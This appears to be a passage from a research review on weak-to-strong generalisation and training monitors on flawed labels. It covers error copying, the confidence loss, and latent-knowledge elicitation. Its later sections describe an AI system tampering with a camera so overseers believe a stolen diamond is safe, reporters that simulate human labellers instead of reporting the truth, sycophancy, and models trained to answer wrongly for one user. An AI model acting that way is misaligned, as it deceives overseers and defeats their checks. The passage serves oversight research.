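Suppose 30 messages are all violations and form six groups of five paraphrases. The reviewer wrongly passes six of the messages, an error rate of 20%. The student must give all five messages in a group the same verdict, and training selects the verdict that matches most of the group's labels.

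| Location of the six wrong labels | Student's errors | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One in each group | 0 | The student corrects all six |
| Five in one group, one in another | 5 | It copies five and corrects one |
| Three in each of two groups | 10 | It copies all six and adds four |

When the errors are scattered, the student would have to mismatch four correct labels to match one wrong one. When five errors fill a whole group, that group has no correct labels to outweigh them. In the last arrangement, wrong labels are the majority in two groups, so the student also gets the four correctly labeled cases there wrong and does worse than the reviewer.

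Lang and colleagues call the helpful property expansion. It concerns any sufficiently large set of wrongly labelled cases and the correctly labelled cases that neighbour at least one of them. Expansion requires the neighbours' share of all correctly labelled cases to be more than c times the set's share of all wrongly labelled cases, for some constant c. In the scattered arrangement, any k of the six wrong cases have 4k of the 24 correct cases as neighbours, so both shares are k/6 and their ratio is 1. When five errors fill a group, they have no correctly labelled neighbours, so the ratio is 0. When two groups have three errors each, the three in one group are half of the wrong cases, but their two correct neighbours are only a twelfth of the correct cases, so the ratio is one sixth.

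The student does not have to be perfectly consistent. Suppose the student gives a random case and a random neighbour of that case different answers at most 2% of the time. Then at most 10% of cases can get a different answer from more than 20% of their neighbours, because a larger share would push the average above 2%. Several earlier analyses required the student to give the same answer throughout almost every neighbourhood, which real classifiers rarely do.

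Whether errors are scattered or clustered depends on which inputs the student treats as similar. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a crude rule for labelling film reviews or other opinions. The rule labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can match these labels perfectly by giving weight to only those two words. It then copies every error and learns nothing about texts that contain neither word. A student that instead fits a linear classifier to SentenceBERT embeddings, a pretrained model's numerical representations of sentences, is more accurate than the rule on the texts the rule labels and reasonably accurate on the rest. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a text that uses "incredible" sarcastically can be close to negative texts that the rule labelled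 correctly.

The message reviewer's blind spot forms a cluster if the monitor represents the messages she misses as similar to one another and different from everything else, but not if it represents them as similar to violations she catches. The pressure towards consistency can also make the monitor less accurate, because it overrides rare correct labels as readily as rare wrong ones. If the reviewer catches a fraudulent payment request that looks like four genuine ones, a monitor that gives all five the majority label will approve it.

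Lang and colleagues proved that a finite sample is enough to check for expansion. Their experiments, which they describe as limited in scope, suggest that expansion holds on some real data. Sorting the sample into correctly and wrongly labelled cases requires true labels.

In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add long numbers, using labels built from the model's own answers to shorter sums. To label 1160 + 2245, they joined the answers to 11 + 22 and 60 + 45, which gives 33105 instead of 3405. The method makes this error whenever a digit has to be carried from one block to the next. The models improved at first and then got worse over repeated rounds.

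When Shin and colleagues removed the sums with such carries from training, the models still learned to solve them. The models probably learned from carries inside a block, which remained in the training data with correct labels, and applied this to other digit positions.

The same filter failed on another task, finding the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The labeling method joined two shorter strings and took the longer of their two longest runs, so it missed any longer run that crossed the join. After those cases were removed, no remaining example had a run longer than the longest run in either part. Accuracy was close to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in either part. The model could not work out the missing answers from the correct labels that remained.

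### Errors the student has not yet learned

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, adjusts the weights in small steps and learns some patterns much sooner than others. Suppose that the true score is x₁, which has variance 1, and that the supervisor's label is x₁ + 5x₂, where x₂ is independent of x₁ and has variance 0.01. Both have mean zero. The labels' average squared error is 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. The student has unlimited labels and starts with both weights at zero. With a step size of 0.5 on half the average squared error, its weights after k steps are

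1 − 0.5^k on x₁ and 5(1 − 0.995^k) on x₂.

| Training steps | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.03 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.24 | 0.0006 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.97 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 4.97 | 0.247 |

After 10 steps, the student has learned nearly all of the truth and about 5% of the supervisor's error. After 1,000 steps, it has copied almost all of the error. Its fit to the labels improves at every step, so the training penalty can't be used to decide when to stop.

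Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, has a similar effect. With independent features, it multiplies each weight by variance/(variance + penalty), using that feature's variance. A penalty of 0.1 keeps 91% of the weight on x₁ and 9% of the weight on x₂, and the student's error is about 0.01.

Both methods help here because the truth depends on a feature that varies a lot and the error depends on one that varies little. If the variances were reversed, the student would learn the error first. Regularisation, the general name for such restraints, can also make the student wrong when the label is right. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that always outputs half of its label. If the truth is 1, this learner outputs 1 when the label is 2, but 0.5 when the label is correct. The bad label produces a better student than the perfect one because the supervisor's error cancels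 the learner's own.

### Easy and hard signals

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses the timing of learning in a small neural network. Each artificial image has one patch of pure noise and two patches that each carry a signal indicating the image's class. Some signals are easy and some are hard. A hard signal can appear as a pattern or as its exact negative, and both mean the same class. The supervisor is a linear network, for which the two versions cancel out, so it is nearly always right when an image has an easy signal and no better than chance when both signals are hard. The student is a two-layer nonlinear network that can classify every image correctly.

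The student learns the hard signals from images that have both an easy and a hard signal. The supervisor uses the easy signal to label those images correctly, and the student learns to associate the hard signal with the same label. It can then classify images with only hard signals more accurately than the supervisor can. In one simulation, 40% of images had only easy signals, 30% had both kinds and 30% had only hard ones. The supervisor mislabeled about half of the images with only hard signals, and its overall accuracy was 85.1%. About a quarter of all images with a hard signal therefore had wrong labels. For their theorems, Oh and colleagues assume that images with both kinds of signal greatly outnumber those with only hard ones.

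The outcome depends on the number of labels. When labels are scarce, the student memorises the noise patches of individual images and ends up matching every label, including the wrong ones. This can be harmless, because those patches do not recur in new images. If there are still enough labels for the student to learn the hard signals too, its error on new images is close to zero. With fewer labels, the memorised noise dominates, and the student's error rate on new images is at least 0.12 times the share of images that have only hard signals. The number of labels needed rises with noise strength and falls when the hard signals are stronger or more often accompany easy ones.

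When labels are abundant, the student learns the signals faster than it memorises noise. Oh and colleagues proved that, early in training, it reaches a point where it gives the right answer on every training image, including those the supervisor mislabelled. A student that stops there is almost always right on new images. In their simulations, accuracy often fell to the supervisor's level or below if training continued, but they did not prove that this must happen.

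Their explanation involves log loss, under which an example influences the next update in proportion to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is how strongly the student favours the example's label. A student that has learned the signals has a large positive z on correct labels and a large negative z on wrong ones. The influence is 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.982 at z = −4, so one wrong label affects the weights about as much as 55 correct ones. The wrong labels can then dominate training despite being a minority, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signals.

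Three simulations matched this account. With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them and was about as accurate as its supervisor on new images. With 2,000 labels, it also fitted them all but was more accurate than the supervisor. With 20,000, it was almost perfect on new images early in training but became less accurate later. Burns and colleagues saw a similar decline with longer training in some of their language model experiments.

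Oh and colleagues also ran a test on pictures of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to make them hard, surrounded each digit with noise, and joined digits in pairs, either both odd or both even. The task was to say whether a pair was odd or even.

| Labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | 2.41 |
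| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | 2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | 0.69 |

The gain rises and then falls, as the theory suggests for students that train for a long time. But the evidence is weak, because each figure is an average of five runs and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points across runs.

### Too many labels

More labels from a supervisor can also remove a student's advantage when both train to completion without regularisation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a supervisor and student that are both linear models with the same p features. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the random errors in those labels become fixed errors in its weights. The student then learns from the supervisor's outputs on m new inputs. Both models fit their labels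 exactly, and if many sets of weights would fit, they use the set with the smallest sum of squares.

If m is at least p, the student has enough equations to determine every weight, so it copies the supervisor exactly and the gain is zero. If m is smaller, the student keeps only part of the supervisor's weights. On average, it keeps more in directions where the inputs vary more. When the truth is concentrated in those directions and the supervisor's errors are not, the student loses a larger fraction of the errors than of the truth. If all directions vary equally, it loses the same fraction of both and cannot improve on the supervisor.

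The number of labels a student needs to outperform its supervisor depends on how quickly the variance falls from one feature to the next and on the noise in the supervisor's own training labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi simulated models with 400 features whose supervisors had learned from 200 examples. In one setting, the student was worse than its supervisor with fewer than about 17 labels and better with more. With a steeper fall in variance and more noise, it was better with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more. In both settings the gain must disappear by 400 labels, because the student then copies its supervisor exactly.

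They then gave the student a richer representation than the supervisor. Each model used its own random combinations of 400 inputs, 16 for the supervisor and 320 for the student. Only 20 of the inputs mattered for the truth. Zeinalpour and Najafi's formulas imply that this student beats its supervisor with between about 45 and 143 labels, and again with more than about 650. In the lower range, the student has too few labels to copy all of the supervisor's error. In the upper range, it has plenty of labels, but its 320 combinations cannot express everything in the supervisor's output, so the projection argument applies again. Simulations followed the predictions closely except near 320 labels, where the fit becomes unstable. If the student had more than 400 combinations and more than 400 labels, neither limit would apply and it would copy its supervisor exactly.

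### Large models and unlimited data

A fully flexible student with unlimited labels and training time copies every systematic error in the labels, because none of the three obstacles stops it. Using a larger model or training for longer can therefore weaken the limits that made the student more accurate than its labels.

Modern language models are expressive, but their labels and training time are limited, and the theory does not yet show how much error those limits filter out. Charikar and colleagues' assumptions fit a pretrained model when only its last layer is trained, because the set of linear functions is convex, but they may not hold when training changes the whole network. Li and Cai's results cover training the whole network only under a linear approximation. Oh and colleagues study a nonlinear student, but it has two layers and learns from artificial images. Zeinalpour and Najafi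 suggest, but do not prove, that their mechanism extends to nonlinear students.

The theories also treat pretraining narrowly. In Charikar and colleagues' analysis, and in Lang and colleagues' example with SentenceBERT, pretraining supplies a fixed representation in which either the truth is simple to express or similar cases lie close together. But a pretrained language model may already be able to do the task, in which case the supervisor's labels may only need to indicate which task is wanted.

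## What do strong pretrained models learn from weaker supervisors?

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether flawed labels can bring out abilities that a pretrained model already has. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. But a model trained on flawed labels might learn to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes instead of using that knowledge.

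### How the experiments worked

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had been trained only to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For each task, they split the training data in half and fine-tuned a small model on the true labels of the first half, continuing its training on that one task. This model, the supervisor, then labeled the second half, and a larger model, the student, was fine-tuned on those labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on true labels and used its performance as the ceiling for the student's.

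They ran this procedure in three settings:

- **Language tasks.** They turned 22 public data sets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, into yes-or-no questions. About half the answers were "yes", so guessing scored 50%. The supervisor's labels were probabilities.
- **Chess puzzles.** The model had to find the best first move. The supervisor learned from 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.
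- **Reward modelling.** A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. The data were comparisons collected for ChatGPT, in which a person had read a conversation and chosen the better of two replies.

Reward modelling is the closest of the three to training a monitor. But its "true" labels are people's choices, so a model gets a perfect score by predicting what people prefer, even when they prefer the worse reply.

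### How much of the gap the students recovered

The students were more accurate than their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, but the performance gap recovered (PGR), given here as a percentage, varied widely.

| Setting | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks (median) | Above 20% even at very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
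| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% at some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR changes little |

On chess puzzles, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students solve fewer puzzles than they could before. These models had already seen many chess games in pretraining. PGR doesn't show this decline because it measures a student's improvement over its supervisor's score, not over its own score before fine-tuning.

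For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's labels to train a slightly larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. Training in these smaller steps raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

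For reward modelling, they suspected that pretrained models do not readily represent the task of comparing two replies, so they first trained the students to predict the text of the conversations and replies, with the human choices removed. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had received the same extra training. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the students may have learned something about good replies from the text itself.

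In a separate chess experiment, Burns and colleagues tested whether correct labels on easy cases are enough by training models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

### The confidence loss

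Burns and colleagues also changed the training penalty so that a student could hold on to its own answer when it disagreed with the label. Let f be the student's probability of "yes" for a case and w the supervisor's. Let h be the student's own verdict, which is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the log loss described earlier. The new penalty is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, h).

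The weight α starts at zero, rises steadily over the first fifth of training, and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the penalty equals ordinary cross-entropy with a blended target:

target = (1 − α)·w + α·h.

Suppose the supervisor gives a case a 0.3 probability of "yes" and the student gives it 0.9. At the start of training, the target is 0.3, which pulls the student towards "no". Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student still learns to answer "yes".

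When α is 0.5 or more, no label can move the target past 0.5 to the side opposite the student's own answer. The supervisor therefore influences which answers the student gives mostly early in training. Later, the penalty mostly reinforces the answers the student already gives, right or wrong.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many of the data sets, the student came close to the ceiling even with the smallest supervisors.

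For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, probably because they had less knowledge of their own to reinforce. It also helped little, or made results worse, when the supervisor and student were close in size, and on data sets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

The threshold t is another obstacle for monitors. Burns and colleagues set it so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited tasks with equal numbers of each answer. For unbalanced tasks, they recommend estimating the share of "yes" cases from the supervisor's predictions. But the message reviewer described earlier flags 14.4% of messages, although only 10% are violations. A threshold set from her labels would push the student to flag too many messages, so the student would learn one of her systematic errors. The method is also practical only when there are few possible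 answers.

### Did the students copy their supervisors' mistakes?

On reward modelling, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate at first, then less accurate well before finishing one pass through the training data. When the difference in size was small, accuracy usually kept rising throughout training. The larger students were probably learning patterns in their supervisors' errors, which also apply to new cases. They could not have been repeating memorised answers, because they had not yet seen any case twice.

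Burns and colleagues measured the loss from stopping training at the wrong time by using true labels to pick the best moment to stop. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On the language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping when the student best matched the supervisor on held-out cases. Developers without true labels can choose a stopping point only by how well the student matches the supervisor, so they cannot recover those 10 points by timing alone.

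The confidence loss reduced this problem. On language tasks with a large gap between supervisor and student, using the true labels instead of the supervisor's to decide when to stop training added about 15 points under ordinary training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Agreement between student and supervisor gives a second measure of copying. On a yes-or-no task, let s be the supervisor's accuracy. Let c be the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and e the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. Then

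- agreement = s·c + (1 − s)·e;
- student accuracy = s·c + (1 − s)·(1 − e).

Since s·c cannot exceed s, any agreement beyond the supervisor's accuracy must come from shared mistakes. If the supervisor is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, they make the same mistake on at least 10% of cases, which is a third of the supervisor's errors. In all three settings, Burns and colleagues found that agreement under ordinary training was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

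Subtracting the first line from the second gives (1 − s)(1 − 2e), so a student's accuracy exceeds its agreement with the supervisor only if it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. In a handful of the cases where the confidence loss worked best, students matched the truth more often than they matched the labels they had learned from.

A student can make the same mistakes as its supervisor without copying them. Some questions are hard for every model, and a student trained on true labels (the ceiling model) would also get some of them wrong. Agreement on errors therefore overstates copying, and the rate at which the ceiling model makes the supervisor's mistakes would be a useful baseline.

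Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students, even though larger models have more capacity to fit any pattern in their labels. This is compatible with the steeper decline in accuracy at large gaps between student and supervisor, because a large student can start further above its supervisor, lose more accuracy during training and still finish with fewer shared mistakes.

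Burns and colleagues accept that with unlimited data, ordinary training should bring the PGR to zero, as the theory in the previous section implies for a fully flexible student. But they trained their students on limited data for at most a few passes, and under those conditions larger models imitated their supervisors less closely.

This may explain why several standard remedies gave no clear improvement. The researchers tried stronger penalties on large weights, limits on how much fine-tuning could change the model, and a training penalty designed for noisy labels. They also had the student rephrase questions and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. They did not fully tune these methods, and they suggest that constraining the weights might matter more when the student can fit the labels well.

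### Errors that are easy to imitate

Burns and colleagues tested that possibility by replacing the supervisor's natural mistakes with artificial ones. In the first test, the supervisor and the student were both linear classifiers that used fixed numerical features a GPT-4-family model had computed for science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student improved little on the supervisor and copied many of its mistakes.

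They then kept the accuracy of the labels the same but placed the mistakes at random, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student came close to the accuracy that supervisor had before they added the noise. The student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the analysis of averaging predicts.

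A second test used full fine-tuning on the language tasks. The researchers started from true labels and reversed enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate. They reversed labels at random in one version, on the longest questions in another, and on the questions that the ceiling model most confidently answered correctly in a third. The PGR varied greatly between versions, even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

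Students often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes in their labels were random, but they often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes when these came from a real supervisor. Copying began much sooner when the mistakes fell on the longest questions, which is a very easy rule to learn.

In the most extreme test, each prompt ended by giving the supervisor's opinion, "correct" or "incorrect", and asking the student for its own. The student could then match the supervisor's labels perfectly by repeating that word.

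| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

Nearly all of the improvement disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much between tasks that the average of 0.046 is hard to distinguish from zero. A monitor could learn to copy the reviewer's decision in the same way if its input includes traces of that decision, such as a case note she wrote after deciding.

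### Why the main results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues attach two caveats to their results. The first is that the mistakes in their labels came from small language models, which the students had no special practice at predicting. A monitor trained on human verdicts may easily predict human judgements, including the errors, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The effect of human errors could then be more like that of the verdict in the prompt than that of the small supervisors' errors.

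The second caveat is that pretraining may already have supplied the answers. The training text probably contained simple science questions like those in one of the 22 data sets, along with human discussion of many of the other tasks. A future model with superhuman abilities would not have read examples of superhuman performance, so labels might not elicit it as easily.

Other experiments confirm that the largest students had already learned much of what they needed before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on true labels with putting five solved examples in the model's prompt, using seven of the language tasks. For the largest models, the five examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) gives a theoretical account of the same pattern, in which a student learns the easy features of a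 task from its teacher and relies on pretraining for hard features that the teacher cannot capture.

Weak labels also changed the students internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a model's internal activations, without changing the model. Probes fitted with true labels were right on 72% of questions on the original models, and on 78% after the models had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. The 78% was also noticeably better than the students' own answers, so the students had come to represent the truth more clearly than their answers showed, though fitting the probes required true labels.

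Burns and colleagues ran a test with images to rule out leaked answers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear classifiers built on DINO, a family of vision models trained on unlabeled images.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller DINO model (ResNet-50) | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
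| Larger DINO model (ViT-B/8) | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

DINO was pretrained without category labels, so the gain did not depend on having learned the answers in pretraining. However, only the final linear layer was trained on AlexNet's labels, which limited the mistakes the students could learn. The projection argument in the previous section may therefore explain part of the improvement.

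*Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding when to rely on a weak teacher, reports results that show how much prior knowledge can inflate a PGR. The results are for Social IQa, one of the 22 language tasks, which tests reasoning about social situations. The supervisor, a model with about 1 billion parameters, was right on 38.5% of questions. A 13-billion-parameter student from the same family was already right on 62.2% before any fine-tuning. Training on the supervisor's labels raised this to 67.0%, and training on true labels instead raised it to 70.3%.

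The PGR is (67.0 − 38.5)/(70.3 − 38.5), or 0.90, when measured from the supervisor's score. The paper measures recovery from the untrained student's score instead, which gives (67.0 − 62.2)/(70.3 − 62.2), or 0.59. The student already beat its supervisor by 23.7 points before training, and by 28.5 points after.

Training contributed more in another family of models. Labels from a supervisor that was 43.6% accurate raised a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 55.8% to 72.2%, close to the 73.4% it reached with true labels. But the labels may have added little knowledge even here. When the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on its own answers, its accuracy rose from 38.5% to 46.5%, about as much as with true labels. A model's own answers contain no information that the model lacks, so the training probably made it better at using what it already knew.

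### Have the findings held up?

In later experiments, students also usually beat their supervisors on language tasks. EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. It tested them on the 22 language tasks and a few others. All the models were almost perfect on four data sets, so there was no gap to recover. The PGR was positive on the other 21. EleutherAI scored the models by how well they ranked cases, so the scores don't count errors caused by a badly placed threshold.

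The evidence for the confidence loss was weaker. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 data sets, but its average advantage was small enough to be due to chance. This is consistent with the original result, because EleutherAI estimated that its models fell in a range of sizes where Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect. EleutherAI's other changes to training, such as using the student to relabel its own training data, did not help consistently. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly all the student's knowledge of these tasks.

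Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at which pairs of models gain most. They trained 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks and measured how similar each supervisor and student were:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities.

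Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors. This fits the artificial-error experiments, since a student is better able to correct mistakes it would not make itself. But this is a correlation across tasks, and other differences between the tasks could contribute to it. Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of leading language models become more alike as the models improve. If that continues, a student may be able to correct fewer of the mistakes in another capable model's labels.

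They also argue that the usual ceiling, the student's performance when trained on true labels, is too low. A supervisor may have knowledge that the student lacks, and a student that combined this knowledge with its own could exceed that ceiling.

Results still conflict on how the gap between supervisor and student affects the student's gains. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which used a different training method to improve chat models' answers, found larger gains when the two were closer in size. This matches the chess results of Burns and colleagues but not their results on language tasks.

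Results on reward modelling have also been poor with newer models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student on three kinds of judgement: which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematical answer is right, and whether a program is correct. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Most methods scored around 0.2 across the tasks.

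Wen and colleagues chose mathematics and code test questions that a model could not answer just by remembering its pretraining data. The low scores on these questions are consistent with the worry that leaked answers inflated the earlier language results, although the models and tasks also differed.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that nine AI agents then searched for better training methods and reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task in five days. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from true labels, so the search relied on information that developers don't have when nobody can judge the answers. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the most successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's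 own training data and systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

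## Will a more capable monitor learn the truth or learn to predict its labellers?

A reviewer's verdicts are usually right about whether a message breaks the rules, and apart from random errors they always match what the reviewer would decide. A monitor trained on them could learn to predict either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argued in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, that a very capable model might learn to predict the reviewer even when it has everything it needs to report the truth.

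### The tampered camera

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans could tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this "latent knowledge" because the predicted footage does not reveal it.

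To access this knowledge, developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The reporter is a monitor, and the people who label its training cases are its reference measure. It could be a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's representation of events into an answer, or a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the plan.

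| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it on camera | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after obvious tampering | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it after undetectable tampering | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

If the training data include cases of undetectable tampering, the human simulator fits the labels better. Without such cases, the two fit equally well, so even with perfect labels, the model's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is a model's tendency to learn one pattern rather than another when both fit the data.

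### Why more labels or more capability may not help

A simplified calculation shows how labelling errors and inductive bias interact. Suppose that training minimises the total penalty on the labels plus a charge for complexity. Let n be the number of labels, e the share with systematic errors, and c the extra penalty for contradicting a wrong label. Let D be the human simulator's complexity charge minus the direct translator's. Training then favours the direct translator only if

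n·e·c < D.

Suppose 1% of labels are systematically wrong, c is 3 and D is 600. The direct translator wins if there are fewer than 20,000 labels, so with 100,000 the human simulator wins. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises this threshold to 200,000 labels. If D is negative, the human simulator wins even with perfect labels.

Christiano and colleagues describe a similar margin of error. If 10,000 labels are enough to train an honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. If training needed a billion labels, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion. They think careful labelling might achieve this, but they regard inductive bias as the more fundamental obstacle.

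Better-informed labellers help only up to a point. A person who operates the vault and tampers with the camera herself can correctly label cases that would fool an observer, and a reporter that simulates the observer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks for every trick an operator might think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still miss a trick that relies on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the same problem would remain for anything they still did not understand.

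A more capable predictor may represent the truth more accurately, but it may also predict people more accurately, and the reporter could reuse that ability to predict its labellers. Translating the predictor's representation into human concepts can also become harder as the predictor grows. If the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, a direct translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond in the room, while simulating a person gets no harder. A more capable system can also find more plans that involve tampering people would not notice.

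The argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues were looking for training methods that work in the worst case, so they rejected a method as soon as they could describe a plausible situation where it would fail.

### The case for learning the truth

Simulating a person could also be more complicated than translating directly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to locate concepts that the predictor already uses. In that case, D would be positive, and perhaps large.

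*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to language models. It cites evidence that networks trained by gradient descent learn simple patterns first. If a model has already learned the intended concept in pretraining, using that concept and failing to match a few labels may be simpler than learning the labeller's habits. Consistent with this, Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes.

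However, some labelling errors also follow simple rules. Harris and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If human raters often reward agreement, a model can fit many of their ratings with the single rule that agreement earns a high rating.

A monitor could also learn something between the pure truth and a complete simulation of a person, such as the correct rule plus an exception ("flag forged invoices, except this kind"). In the calculation above, D would then include only what the exception adds. Whether a monitor copies a blind spot may therefore depend more on how easily the monitor can represent the blind spot than on how complicated the reviewer is. This fits the tests in which students quickly copied errors placed on the longest questions.

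### Telling the two apart

Ordinary accuracy against the labels cannot distinguish a monitor that reports the truth from one that predicts its labeller. Other observations can.

| Observation | Monitor reports the truth | Monitor predicts its labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that a trusted check shows the labeller got wrong | It contradicts the labeller | It repeats the error |
| More labels from the same source | It repeats no more systematic errors | It repeats them more reliably |
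| Two nearly identical thefts, only one with visible signs of tampering | It reports both | It reports only the visible one |

The last comparison needs no true labels, only a person who notices that the answers are inconsistent. Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical version. Suppose a certain kind of action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance of protecting the diamond, but people believe that both chances are 1%. The camera shows a diamond about half the time, and a person who sees it thinks it equally likely that the diamond is safe or that something has tampered with the camera. Averaged over all such actions, a human simulator reports about a 25% chance of each and almost never both. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. This negative correlation is a sign that the reporter is reproducing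 human inference.

Developers could penalise such inconsistencies during training, but a capable reporter might then learn to make its false answers consistent.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give wrong answers to questions the models could answer correctly. The researchers fine-tuned eight openly available language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, making 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. In film and product reviews, he looked for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones.

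The researchers then fitted linear probes to the models' internal activations, using only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions. The truth and the model's output should match on those questions, so a probe could learn to track either. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of Bob's questions, where the two often differ.

The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, probes fitted to Bob's own answers scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best method trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when they did not restrict training to easy questions and testing to hard ones.

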